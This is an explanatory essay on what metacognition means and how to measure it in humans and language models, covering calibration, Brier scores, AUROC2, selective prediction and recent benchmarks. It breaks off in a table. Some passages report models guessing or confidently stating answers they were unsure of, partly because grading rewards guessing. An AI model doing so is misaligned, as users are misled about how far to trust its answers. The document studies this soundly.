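# Defining and Measuring Metacognition in Learning Systems

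## What metacognition is and what a test of it must show

Metacognition is the ability of a person, an animal or a machine to monitor its own thinking and act on what it finds. A student who rereads a chapter because she notices she hasn't understood it and a witness who warns the court that she may have the date wrong are both using metacognition. The subject became prominent in psychology in the 1970s and 1980s, largely through research on how children learn and how memory fails. Since about 2023, computer scientists have been asking whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have metacognition.

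Their answers conflict, partly because they use "metacognition" in at least four senses. Each sense calls for a different test, and a system can pass one and fail another.

### The task and the judgment about the task

The first-order task is the task itself, such as answering a question, recalling a list of words, or spotting a faint light. The second-order judgment is about one's own performance on that task, and is most often a rating of confidence in an answer. Psychologists also call the two "type 1" and "type 2".

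Confidence is second-order, or metacognitive, when it is about one's own judgment. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, point out that a person can be more or less confident that Manchester United will win the Premier League, but that this is uncertainty about the world. For the metacognitive kind, they use the philosopher Peter Carruthers's example of someone who judges the leftmost of nine lines to be the longest and at the same time judges that this judgment may well be mistaken. Some evidence suggests that second-order judgment is more than a by-product of skill at the first-order task. Studies of neurological patients in the 1980s suggested that a brain lesion can impair people's judgments about their own memory while leaving the memory itself intact.

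The developmental psychologist John Flavell opened a well-known 1979 paper with an example in which children studied some material until they said they were ready to recall it. The older children were usually right and recalled everything, while the younger ones usually were not ready. Recall is the first-order task here, and "I'm ready" is the second-order judgment. The judgment matters because it leads the child to stop studying, when another ten minutes might have been enough for a younger child to do perfectly well.

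Monitoring is assessing one's own processing, as the child does when she decides that she is ready. Control is changing one's behaviour because of that assessment. The memory psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described a lower level that does the task and an upper level that keeps a rough model of the lower one. The upper level receives information from the lower one in monitoring and sends it instructions in control. Nelson and Narens treated people as "imperfect measuring devices of their own internal processes" (quoted in Katyal and Fleming), so experiments are needed to find out how accurately a given person monitors.

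Monitoring and control do not always occur together. A student can know that she has not learned a chapter and go to bed anyway. Another student, who rereads every chapter twice out of routine, appears to be controlling her study well, but she has not assessed whether she has learned the material.

Flavell also distinguished metacognitive knowledge from metacognitive experience. Metacognitive knowledge consists of standing beliefs about oneself, such as the belief that one is better at tennis than at golf. Metacognitive experience is what arises during a task, such as a sinking feeling at a particular exam question. Each influences the other. For example, a student who has enough sinking feelings in physics exams revises her opinion of her aptitude for physics and perhaps drops the subject. The distinction matters for testing because a system could correctly believe that it gets about seven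 in ten questions right without knowing which ones it gets wrong.

Second-order judgments also differ in timing. Some come before the answer, such as a judgment of learning ("I will remember this tomorrow") or a feeling of knowing, the sense that one would recognise a name one cannot recall. Others, such as confidence in an answer, come after it. Only later judgments can draw on the act of answering, for instance on how quickly the answer came. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe a way to measure confidence after the answer in language models. Once the model has answered a question, the researcher uses a separate prompt to ask it whether that answer is true, then computes a confidence score from the probabilities the model assigns to "true" and "false".

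Finally, a system's confidence can be measured from its reports or its behaviour. A report states confidence in words or as a number. Behaviour is what the system does when being right has consequences. Rats can't report their confidence, so researchers measure how long they wait for a food reward. A rat waits longer when it is surer of its decision, and Steyvers and Peters cite work in which these waiting times map closely onto the explicit confidence reports of humans and monkeys.

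Language models, by contrast, readily report their confidence, but those reports are hard to trust. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the blogger zxsimon argues that the number may be an artefact of how developers trained the model, and that even a model with accurate numbers may ignore them when it decides what to do next. zxsimon proposes offering the model bets. Suppose a right answer wins 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and declining to answer scores 0. Answering has a positive expected score only if *p* − 4(1 − *p*) is above zero, where *p* is the chance of being right, so a model that answers is acting as if *p* were above 80%. This inference holds only if the model acts to maximise its expected score, since a reckless model would answer at any *p*.

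### Why the definition comes before the test

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on language models and finds no agreed definition of metacognition. Many papers use the word for a model reviewing and revising its answer, which only loosely matches what psychologists mean. Other researchers use it more strictly. One group means the ability to evaluate one's competence from internal representations. Another uses "metacognitive confidence" to mean a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is correct. A third requires the model to maintain its performance by changing strategy when the task's constraints change.

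No single test could serve all of these. A belief that counts as metacognition whether or not it is true can't be scored against an answer key, and a change of strategy will show up only in a task whose constraints change partway through. Steyvers and Peters attribute part of the disagreement over whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge to this variety of methods.

A more basic reason to settle the definition first is that a score is evidence of an ability only if systems without the ability would be less likely to get that score. In symbols, P(score | ability) must be larger than P(score | no ability), and the ratio of the two measures how strong the evidence is. When the ratio is 1, even a high score is no evidence of the ability.

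Questionnaires about one's own memory fail by this standard. One that psychologists have used for decades asks, "How is your memory compared to what it was one year ago?" A person with a good memory and good insight will give a favourable answer, but Katyal and Fleming observe that a person with a poor memory and poor insight may do the same, having not noticed the decline. Even when a memory test shows that someone has rated her memory far too highly, this single comparison cannot distinguish a lack of insight from a tendency to give high ratings. Researchers therefore collect judgments over many trials and check whether confidence rises and falls with performance.

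But which systems are the ones without the ability? Nobody can say until they have said what the ability is.

### Three systems and four definitions

Three imaginary systems each answer the same 100 questions and get 70 right. After every answer, the system gives its confidence that the answer is correct.

| System | Stated confidence | Number of answers | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 |
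| B | 99% | 70 | 70 |
| B | 95% | 30 | 0 |
| C | 90% | 60 | 54 |
| C | 40% | 40 | 16 |

All three are equally good at the first-order task. Which has the best metacognition?

On one view, metacognition is calibrated confidence, meaning that about 70% of the answers to which a system assigns 70% confidence should be right. A and C are both perfectly calibrated, since 54 is 90% of 60 and 16 is 40% of 40. B is very poorly calibrated, because its average confidence is 97.8% and it assigns 95% to thirty answers that are all wrong.

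Metacognition can also be defined as the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, and by that definition B is perfect. Its confidence levels are far too high, but they are always higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, so a user who learned to discard every answer marked 95% would keep 70 right answers and no wrong ones. A's confidence levels would not help that user separate right answers from wrong ones. C is in between. Keeping only its 90% answers leaves 54 right and 6 wrong, and discards 16 right ones.

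Other researchers hold that metacognition is acting on one's own uncertainty, so for them the table leaves out the evidence that matters. Suppose each system can decline to answer, and scores 1 point for a right answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. A system that treated its stated confidence as accurate would answer whenever that confidence was above 50%. A would then answer everything and score 40, and so would B, because even its lower confidence level of 95% is above 50%. C would answer sixty questions and score 48. But if B declined whenever its confidence dropped to 95%, it would score 70, the most any of the three could get, even though its confidence reports would be the same.

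The remaining view is that metacognition is access to one's own internal states, so the source of the numbers matters. Suppose C's sixty high-confidence questions were about European capitals and the other forty were about organic chemistry. Anyone who had seen C's earlier results could assign 90% to the capitals questions and 40% to the chemistry questions without any information from inside C, and C may have done no more than that. A could have taken its 70% from a record of its earlier scores. B's numbers are harder to explain this way because they track success question by question, but an outsider who knew the subject could also produce them by checking B's answers.

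If a one-line program that prints "70%" after each answer replaced A's confidence ratings, the calibration would still be perfect. Someone who equates metacognition with calibration must either accept that the program has supplied metacognition or change the definition. On any of the other views, the program has perfect calibration without metacognition, so perfect calibration alone is not evidence of metacognition.

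### Google DeepMind's framework and its contest

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for tracking progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with the full breadth of human cognitive ability. The paper divides cognition into ten faculties, one of which is metacognition. For each faculty, it proposes placing AI systems on the range of scores from a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education who do the same tasks under the same conditions. It also recommends test items that the systems have never seen, because a system that has already seen the solutions can score well without having the ability being tested.

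The paper defines metacognition as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes together with its ability to monitor and control them. According to an appendix, knowledge includes knowing one's limitations, though the paper concedes that this might be just a special case of knowledge about the world. Monitoring includes "confidence calibration", which is accurately estimating how likely a response is to be correct, and "error monitoring", which is noticing when one has made a mistake. Control includes correcting errors and choosing how to study. The framework deliberately covers what a system accomplishes and not how, so it mostly cannot address whether the system has access to its internal states.

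The breadth of this definition complicates scoring. Suppose System A does well on knowledge of its limitations but has no error monitoring, while System B has perfect error monitoring but terrible calibration. Burnell and colleagues say the simplest way to score a faculty would be to aggregate its task results, though they think a statistical model of the underlying abilities could do better. A plain average might well give A and B the same score, even though their strengths and weaknesses differ.

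The paper finds large gaps in the existing tests of several faculties, including metacognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), an announcement published the next day, listed the five with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions (such as planning and inhibition) and social cognition. It also dropped control from the definition of metacognition, leaving knowledge and monitoring. A contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, accompanied the announcement and gave entrants a month to design tests for any of the five faculties. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and four grand prizes of $25,000 each.

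zxsimon entered the metacognition track with a partner and thought about bets there, but got stuck on what exercising metacognition actually amounts to. The pair won a prize in the executive functions track instead, with a set of simple turn-based games in which the goal or the rules may shift midway. As for metacognition, nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece and a thin source, reports that the results came out on 1 June and that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a benchmark of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The piece takes its title from a different winning entry, which commenters on the forum Hacker News dismissed as machine-written, and most of it is about the risks of building software with AI-generated code. It does not explain how GAUGE works, and "recognise their own uncertainty" would fit a test of calibration, a test of sorting right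 answers from wrong ones, or a test of when a model declines to answer. A, B and C would finish in a different order on each.

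## First view: metacognition is calibrated confidence

A calibrated answerer's stated confidence is the probability that its answer is right, so a user can rely on it directly when deciding whether to act. Suppose that, as in zxsimon's bet, a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, so acting gains points on average only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. A user who trusts C acts on its sixty 90% answers and gains 54 − 24 = 30 points. If she trusts A, she never acts, because 70% is too low, and she scores zero. If she trusts B, she acts on all hundred answers and loses 50 points.

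This usefulness is the main argument for defining metacognition as calibration. Someone who sees only a calibrated confidence number can't do better than take it at face value, whatever the stakes. Calibration is also easy to check. A researcher needs only a task with right and wrong answers and a record of stated confidence, so she can test a student, a weather forecaster and a chatbot in the same way without examining how any of them works. The definition also fits ordinary usage fairly well, since we'd hesitate to say someone had self-knowledge if she was wrong half the times she felt certain.

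### Measuring the gap

Let *C* be the confidence a system states in an answer, and let *Z* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The system is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *c* that it uses,

Pr(*Z* = 1 | *C* = *c*) = *c*.

The idea owes much to weather forecasting. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid required that it rain on about a fraction *t* of the days when a forecaster gives a chance *t* of rain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a minimal requirement, that the average forecast match the overall frequency of rain. The minimal requirement is very weak. A system could meet it by claiming 100% confidence in thirty wrong answers and 57% in seventy right ones, because its average confidence would be about 70%, the same as its accuracy.

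The usual summary number is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |average confidence in bin *b* − share right in bin *b*|.

A and C both have an ECE of 0. B's ECE depends on the bins. If its 99% and 95% answers go into separate bins, the ECE is 0.292. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models using ten bins of equal width, which would put both levels in the top bin and lower B's ECE to 0.278.

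That difference is small, but wide bins can hide an error entirely. A system might give 72% confidence on half its answers and get half of those right, and give 78% on the other half and get them all right. Its confidence is 22 points too high on the first half and 22 points too low on the second. In a single bin from 70% to 80%, however, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is 0. Very narrow bins can make a perfectly calibrated system look miscalibrated. If its confidences vary slightly around 70% and each answer gets its own bin, every gap is about 0.3 or 0.7, and the ECE is about 0.42.

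### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average of (*c* − *z*)² over all answers, where *z* is 1 or 0, so lower is better. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a system gets the best expected score by stating what it really believes. Suppose a system believes that its answer has a chance *p* of being right and states *c*. Its expected penalty is

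*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)².

Once the system has chosen an answer, it can't change the *p*(1 − *p*) term. The other term is zero when *c* = *p* and positive otherwise, so reporting confidence above or below *p* worsens the expected score.

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between *c* and *z*, a system whose actual confidence was 70% would have an expected penalty of 0.42 if it reported 70%, but only 0.30 if it reported 100%. The logarithmic score is proper. Its penalty is −ln of the probability the system gave to what actually happened, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1.2 at 70% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

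These incentives matter for interpreting an experiment. Steyvers and Peters point out that people's apparent over- or underconfidence may be mathematically optimal given their goals, for instance if they care most about avoiding high-confidence errors. A researcher who wants honest probabilities should therefore use a proper score and tell participants about it.

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed that the Brier score splits into three parts:

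Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the share of right answers at that confidence. Despite its name, it raises the score, so a higher value is worse. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share of right answers at each confidence level and the overall share, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty is *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is overall accuracy. It is 0.21 for A, B and C because all three get 70% right.

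| System | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.271 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.271 |
| C | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

C's resolution, for example, is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.06. C has the best total score. A is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. B has the worst score, even though it has all the resolution that 70% accuracy allows. Yet a user who could study the systems' records before relying on one would surely pick B.

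### Calibration without self-knowledge

The one-line program that prints "70%" after every answer is a problem for this view. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) states that, in general, a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has zero ECE. Whoever sets the constant needs to know only that accuracy.

A forecaster doesn't need even this one fact. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that she can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, without knowing anything about what produces them, as long as she randomises her forecasts and learns each outcome afterwards. If she didn't randomise, an opponent who controlled the weather could work out each forecast in advance. He could make it rain whenever she gave rain less than a 50% chance and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast would be at least 50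 percentage points off.

Foster later published a simpler proof, which goes roughly like this. The forecaster announces one of ten ranges: 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. For each range, she tracks how many more rainy days there have been than its upper edge allows, or how many fewer than its lower edge requires. If she has announced 60–70% on a hundred days and it rained on 73 of them, that range has an excess of 3. Whenever some range has neither an excess nor a shortfall, she announces it. Otherwise, the bottom range must have an excess and the top range a shortfall, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% or more than 100% of days. There must then be two neighbouring ranges where the lower one has an excess and the upper one has a shortfall.

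She chooses between those neighbours at random, with odds that depend on their tallies. Suppose 60–70% has an excess of 3 and 70–80% a shortfall of 1. She announces 60–70% with probability ¼ and 70–80% with probability ¾. Rain adds 0.3 to the excess or takes 0.3 off the shortfall, depending on which range she announced, and a dry day takes 0.7 off the excess or adds 0.7 to the shortfall. Because ¼ × 3 equals ¾ × 1, the main effects on the sum of the squared tallies cancel on average, whether or not it rains. The remaining effect adds at most 1 a day to that sum. After 10,000 days a typical tally is therefore no more than about 100, and after a million days no more than about 1,000, which is 0.1% of the days.

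The same reasoning applies to predicting whether an answer is right instead of whether it will rain. A program that never read a question could attach calibrated confidence to a quiz-taker's answers if someone told it after each question whether the answer was right, but it would be strange to call this metacognition.

An outsider can also fix a system's confidence afterwards. Given B's record, a statistician would write a two-line table that replaces 99% with 100% and 95% with 0%. If B carried on as before, the new numbers would give it a Brier score of 0 without any change to B itself. Machine-learning engineers routinely make this kind of correction. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of the time were badly overconfident. Dividing each network's raw output scores by a single constant, chosen using a separate set of labelled examples, removed most of the error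 without changing the network's answers.

Rescaling can't separate A's right answers from its wrong ones, because A gives them all the same confidence. More generally, relabelling confidence levels can correct reliability, the component of the Brier score that corresponds to calibration, but it can't add resolution. An outsider could therefore calibrate a system's confidence using only a lookup table.

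### What a defender can reply

The obvious response is to score resolution too, meaning whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Most recent work on language models does something like this. *CALIBER* (2026), for example, reports a measure of resolution alongside ECE and the Brier score. Scoring resolution rules out the constant forecaster, but anyone who requires it has conceded that calibration alone isn't metacognition.

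A reply closer to the original idea is to require calibration within many subgroups of questions as well as overall. Computer scientists call this multicalibration. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 in work on the fairness of predictions about people. Suppose that A, like C, got 54 of 60 questions about European capitals right and 16 of 40 about organic chemistry. Its 70% confidence is then 20 points too low for the capitals and 30 points too high for the chemistry, so A is not multicalibrated.

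But someone has to list the subgroups beforehand. C passes when the groups are capitals and chemistry, though it might fail if one of the groups were countries that have moved their capital. If each question were its own group, only 0% and 100% would ever be correct. A standard procedure can also achieve multicalibration from outside the system. It finds a listed group where the confidence is off, shifts the confidence there, and repeats. Each shift lowers the squared error, so the process must stop. Applied to A, it raises confidence in the capitals answers to 90% and lowers confidence in the chemistry answers to 40%, making A's confidence the same as C's.

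Perhaps the better reply is that all of these tricks need past results on similar questions. The constant forecaster needs an accuracy figure, Foster and Vohra's forecaster needs feedback, and the statistician needs B's record. If a system is calibrated on a kind of question it has never seen, with no feedback, then these tricks, the simplest explanations, can't be the reason. The system could still be judging difficulty from the questions alone, as a good teacher would.

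### Figures for language models

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, judging by the probabilities the models assigned to the options. This may just reflect how the models are trained. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and the standard penalty for a bad prediction is the logarithmic score, which is proper. Kalai and colleagues show that if scaling a group of the model's probabilities up or down would bring them closer to the true frequencies, it would also reduce the penalty, so training should remove that kind of error. OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which they reprint, show that the model was well calibrated after this stage and noticeably less so after the reinforcement learning that followed.

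In more recent tests, models state their confidence as a number. ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, has 200 private multiple-choice questions, fifty in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models each answered every question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141 depending on how much reasoning it did, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with 25% confidence every time. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

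ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat these as calibration scores and conclude that the best models match or beat the human baseline. Murphy's split suggests something else. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, so its uncertainty term is 0.143, and a constant 82.7% would have earned it that score. Its actual confidence ratings improved on the constant by 0.040. The volunteer got only 70.5% right, for an uncertainty term of 0.208, and improved on the constant by 0.103. The two finished almost level because the model knew more answers, and the human's confidence was doing over twice as much work. One volunteer is thin evidence about people in general, but the arithmetic shows why a Brier score by itself shouldn't rank systems on metacognition when their accuracy differs.

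Calibration is worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page reports the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight. In late November 2026, its most accurate model answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39 points. When the test first appeared, models typically answered under 10% correctly and had a calibration error above 80 points.

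Possibly none of that improvement is better self-assessment. A model that stated 94% confidence on every question would have an error of 84 points if it got a tenth of them right, and 39 if it got 55% right. The next two models on the leaderboard are more informative because both get about 46% right, but their errors are 20 and 51. An error of 51 is close to the 54 that a model would get by always reporting complete certainty, while a model can reach 20 only by often reporting much lower confidence.

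Claude Opus 4.6, joint best on ConfidenceBench and if anything underconfident there in every category, has an error of 46 on this exam. Part of the reason is probably how the exam's makers chose the questions. They considered a question only if several leading models of the time got it wrong. Selecting questions this way makes even a calibrated system look overconfident. If we kept only the six wrong answers from the sixty that C gave with 90% confidence, C would still appear 90% confident but would score zero. The models now on the leaderboard mostly came later, but they may well have the same weaknesses as the models used to filter the questions. Mistakes in the answer key would also make models look more overconfident, because some confident right answers would be marked wrong. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse,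 which suggested that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's makers partially replicated that finding and have been revising the questions since.

Still, selection is unlikely to be the full explanation. Liu and colleagues find that small models tend to be overconfident on every kind of task, and large models on difficult tasks. So we can only judge whether a model is calibrated on a specified set of questions.

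### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess when uncertain because of how they are tested. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. Developers who select models by these scores therefore favor models that guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

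Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold *t* with each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only when *p* is above *t*, as in zxsimon's bet, where a penalty of 4 put the threshold at 80%. A threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but the formula gives 3.) They say a model has behavioural calibration if, at every threshold, it answers when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and otherwise declines.

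The grading method can change which model looks better. Anthropic reports that, on factual questions that must be answered from memory, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Mythos 5.1 therefore does better if only right answers count, but scores slightly lower on Anthropic's net score.

The argument about incentives is sound, but it addresses only whether to answer, and a model can answer while also stating its confidence. If a grader accepted "probably 1912, but I'm only 30% sure" as right, a model could guess at every question and stay perfectly calibrated. Right-or-wrong grading doesn't reward the model for honestly stating the 30%, and a grader who marks hedged answers as wrong discourages it. Showing that guessing raises scores also doesn't establish how much of today's overconfidence comes from that incentive. To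 find out, researchers would have to compare models trained under the two kinds of grading but otherwise alike. Whatever the cause, models are still overconfident. Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

### The experiment this view requires

A researcher who accepts this view should ask for a probability with every answer, tell the system beforehand that she will grade it with a proper scoring rule, and give no feedback until the end. She should use new questions and not select them by whether similar models failed them. She should also vary the difficulty without telling the system. If a system gets 90% right on one set and 40% on another, its average confidence should move from about 90% to about 40%. A system that has only learned to give 70% every time will be 20 points too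 low on the first set and 30 points too high on the second.

She should name any subgroups before seeing the results, and report reliability and resolution separately, alongside the score the system would have earned by always stating a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. The test also has to be large. With 100 answers at a stated confidence of 70%, chance can easily move the share of right answers 9 points either way, and reducing that margin to 5 points takes more than 300 answers at that confidence level.

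On this view, a system with metacognition should keep its reliability term near zero on question sets and subgroups for which nobody has adjusted its confidence. If the term stays near zero only on the kinds of question used for the adjustment, the calibration should be credited to whoever made the adjustment rather than to the system.

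## Second view: metacognition is telling one's right answers from one's wrong ones

Outsiders can easily repair a system's confidence levels, so perhaps the levels aren't what we should call metacognition. In zxsimon's bet, a user who trusted B's stated confidence lost 50 points. If someone told her to ignore every answer marked 95%, she would gain 70, more than twice what she gained with C. No such advice could help her with A, because A gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence level.

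The second view therefore equates metacognition with knowing which of one's answers to doubt. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish it from metacognitive bias, the tendency to give high or low confidence ratings whether or not one is right. Their example is someone who, like B, is far too confident but is always more confident in her right answers than in her wrong ones. She gets 60% of general-knowledge questions right, and rates her confidence at 90% for every right answer and 80% for every wrong one.

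The case for this view is that wrong confidence levels are easy to correct, unlike missing information about which answers are right. Someone could improve A's ratings only by looking at the individual questions, which amounts to doing A's self-assessment for it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) reports this pattern in image and language classifiers. Rescaling a classifier's scores by a constant improved its calibration but barely improved its ranking of answers. Improving the ranking required methods that used richer information about each input.

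### Phi, gamma and AUROC2

All the usual measures of sensitivity start from a table of counts. This is C's:

| C's answers | 90% confidence | 40% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 54 | 16 |
| Wrong | 6 | 24 |

Phi is the ordinary correlation between confidence and accuracy. With 1 for right, 0 for wrong, 1 for high confidence and 0 for low, C's phi is

(54 × 24 − 16 × 6) / √(70 × 30 × 60 × 40) = 0.53.

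Gamma, long the favourite in memory research, compares pairs of answers. C has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them and the lower confidence in 16 × 6 = 96. The other 708 are ties. Gamma leaves out the ties:

gamma = (1,296 − 96) / (1,296 + 96) = 0.86.

AUROC2 counts each tie as half:

AUROC2 = (1,296 + 354) / 2,100 = 0.786.

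AUROC2 is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The name is short for the area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, the researcher takes each possible confidence cut-off, plots the share of right answers at or above it against the share of wrong answers at or above it, and joins the points. For example, 77% of C's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones have confidence of at least 90%, which gives one point on C's curve.

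| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | undefined | 1 | 0.53 |
| Gamma | undefined | 1 | 0.86 |
| AUROC2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.786 |

Phi and gamma are undefined for A because its confidence never varies. Gamma also ignores ties, so a system that sorts its answers poorly can still get a perfect gamma. Suppose a system with the same 70 right answers as A gave 99% confidence to one of them, 50% to one wrong answer and 70% to everything else. Its gamma would be 1, but its AUROC2 would be only 0.52.

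Fleming and Lau recommend AUROC2 over phi and gamma because bias distorts the other two. Imagine a person who feels sure of 40 right answers and 3 wrong ones, half-sure of 20 right and 9 wrong, and doubtful about 10 right and 18 wrong. A researcher lets her say only "high" or "low". If she calls the half-sure answers high, her phi is 0.47 and her gamma 0.80. If she calls them low, phi drops to 0.44 and gamma rises to 0.85, although her insight is the same. AUROC2 hardly moves, from 0.73 to 0.74. (With all three levels available, it would be 0.80, so a coarse scale hides some of what she knows.)

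In practice, AUROC2 does shift somewhat with overall confidence. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, recoded the ratings in three sets of perception experiments to raise confidence. On average, phi rose by about 0.8 standard deviations, gamma fell by 0.6, and AUROC2 rose by 0.5. AUROC2 depends much more strongly on skill, and rises as the first-order task gets easier.

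### Selective prediction

Engineers use the same ability when they let a system decline the questions it is likely to get wrong. Such a system has two parts, one that produces answers and one that scores them, and it gives an answer only if the score reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, called the relation between them the risk-coverage trade-off. Plotting risk at every coverage gives a curve, and these are some points on it for the three systems, with ties broken at random:

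| Coverage | A's risk | B's risk | C's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| 80% | 30% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

By answering only its sixty confident questions, C cuts its error rate from 30% to 10%.

Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a system falls short of a perfect sorter with the same overall accuracy *a*. At coverage *c*, the perfect sorter's accuracy is 1 when *c* ≤ *a* and *a*/*c* when *c* > *a*. System B matches the perfect sorter at every coverage. System C falls furthest short at 70% coverage, where it makes about 12 errors in every 70 answers and a perfect sorter would make none.

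Part of a shortfall can come from the task's unpredictability rather than from the system. Suppose A had to guess the colour of balls drawn at random from an urn in which 70% of the balls are red. It should always say red with 70% confidence, and nothing inside A could reveal which guesses would be wrong. Rabanser and Papernot count this kind of unpredictability as a separate source of the shortfall, alongside errors in ranking. So an AUROC2 of 0.5 shows that a system didn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, but it doesn't show that the system could have done so.

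A single AUROC2 can also leave out what a particular user cares about. Suppose system D is certain of 30 answers, all of them right, and gives 57% confidence to the other 70, of which 40 are right. Its AUROC2 is 0.71, below C's. But D is the better choice for someone who needs only 30 answers and can't tolerate a mistake, because its risk at 30% coverage is zero. At 60% coverage, C is better, with a risk of 10% compared with D's 21%.

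### Judging before and after answering

A researcher can ask a system to predict whether it will get a question right, or to judge its answer after giving it. AUROC2 can score both kinds of judgment, but the two scores may measure different things because the judgments can use different information.

Before answering a question, a person can judge whether she will be right by how familiar the topic feels or how hard such questions usually are. Afterwards, she can also check the answer itself. For example, most people would predict that they would fail to find two factors of 8,633, but someone who has written down 89 × 97 can confirm it in a minute. An answer can also mislead, as when a wrong name comes to mind so readily that it feels right.

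Timing matters even among judgments made before a test. Fleming and Lau describe a classic finding that people predict better what they will remember if they wait a while after studying. The likely reason is that by then they have to consult long-term memory, which is what the test will draw on. (Many studies of this kind relied on gamma, so some of the detail may need rechecking.)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, built a version of each design for language models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). For the judgment after answering, they used the true-or-false prompt that Steyvers and Peters describe, and called the probability the model gave to "true" P(True). The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, filling in a missing word, mathematical word problems and programming. Answers with P(True) above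 50% were right considerably more often than answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. On the short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them improved its judgments.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained the model to estimate, before it answers, the probability that it knows the answer, which they call P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, graded them, and trained an extra output of the network to predict the share of right answers from the question alone. The model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. P(IK) rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training had used only questions without supporting text.

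Training on trivia generalized better to some tasks than to others. Unlike AUROC2, which is computed over single answers, the scores below measure how well P(IK) separated questions the model usually got right from the rest.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and programming |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
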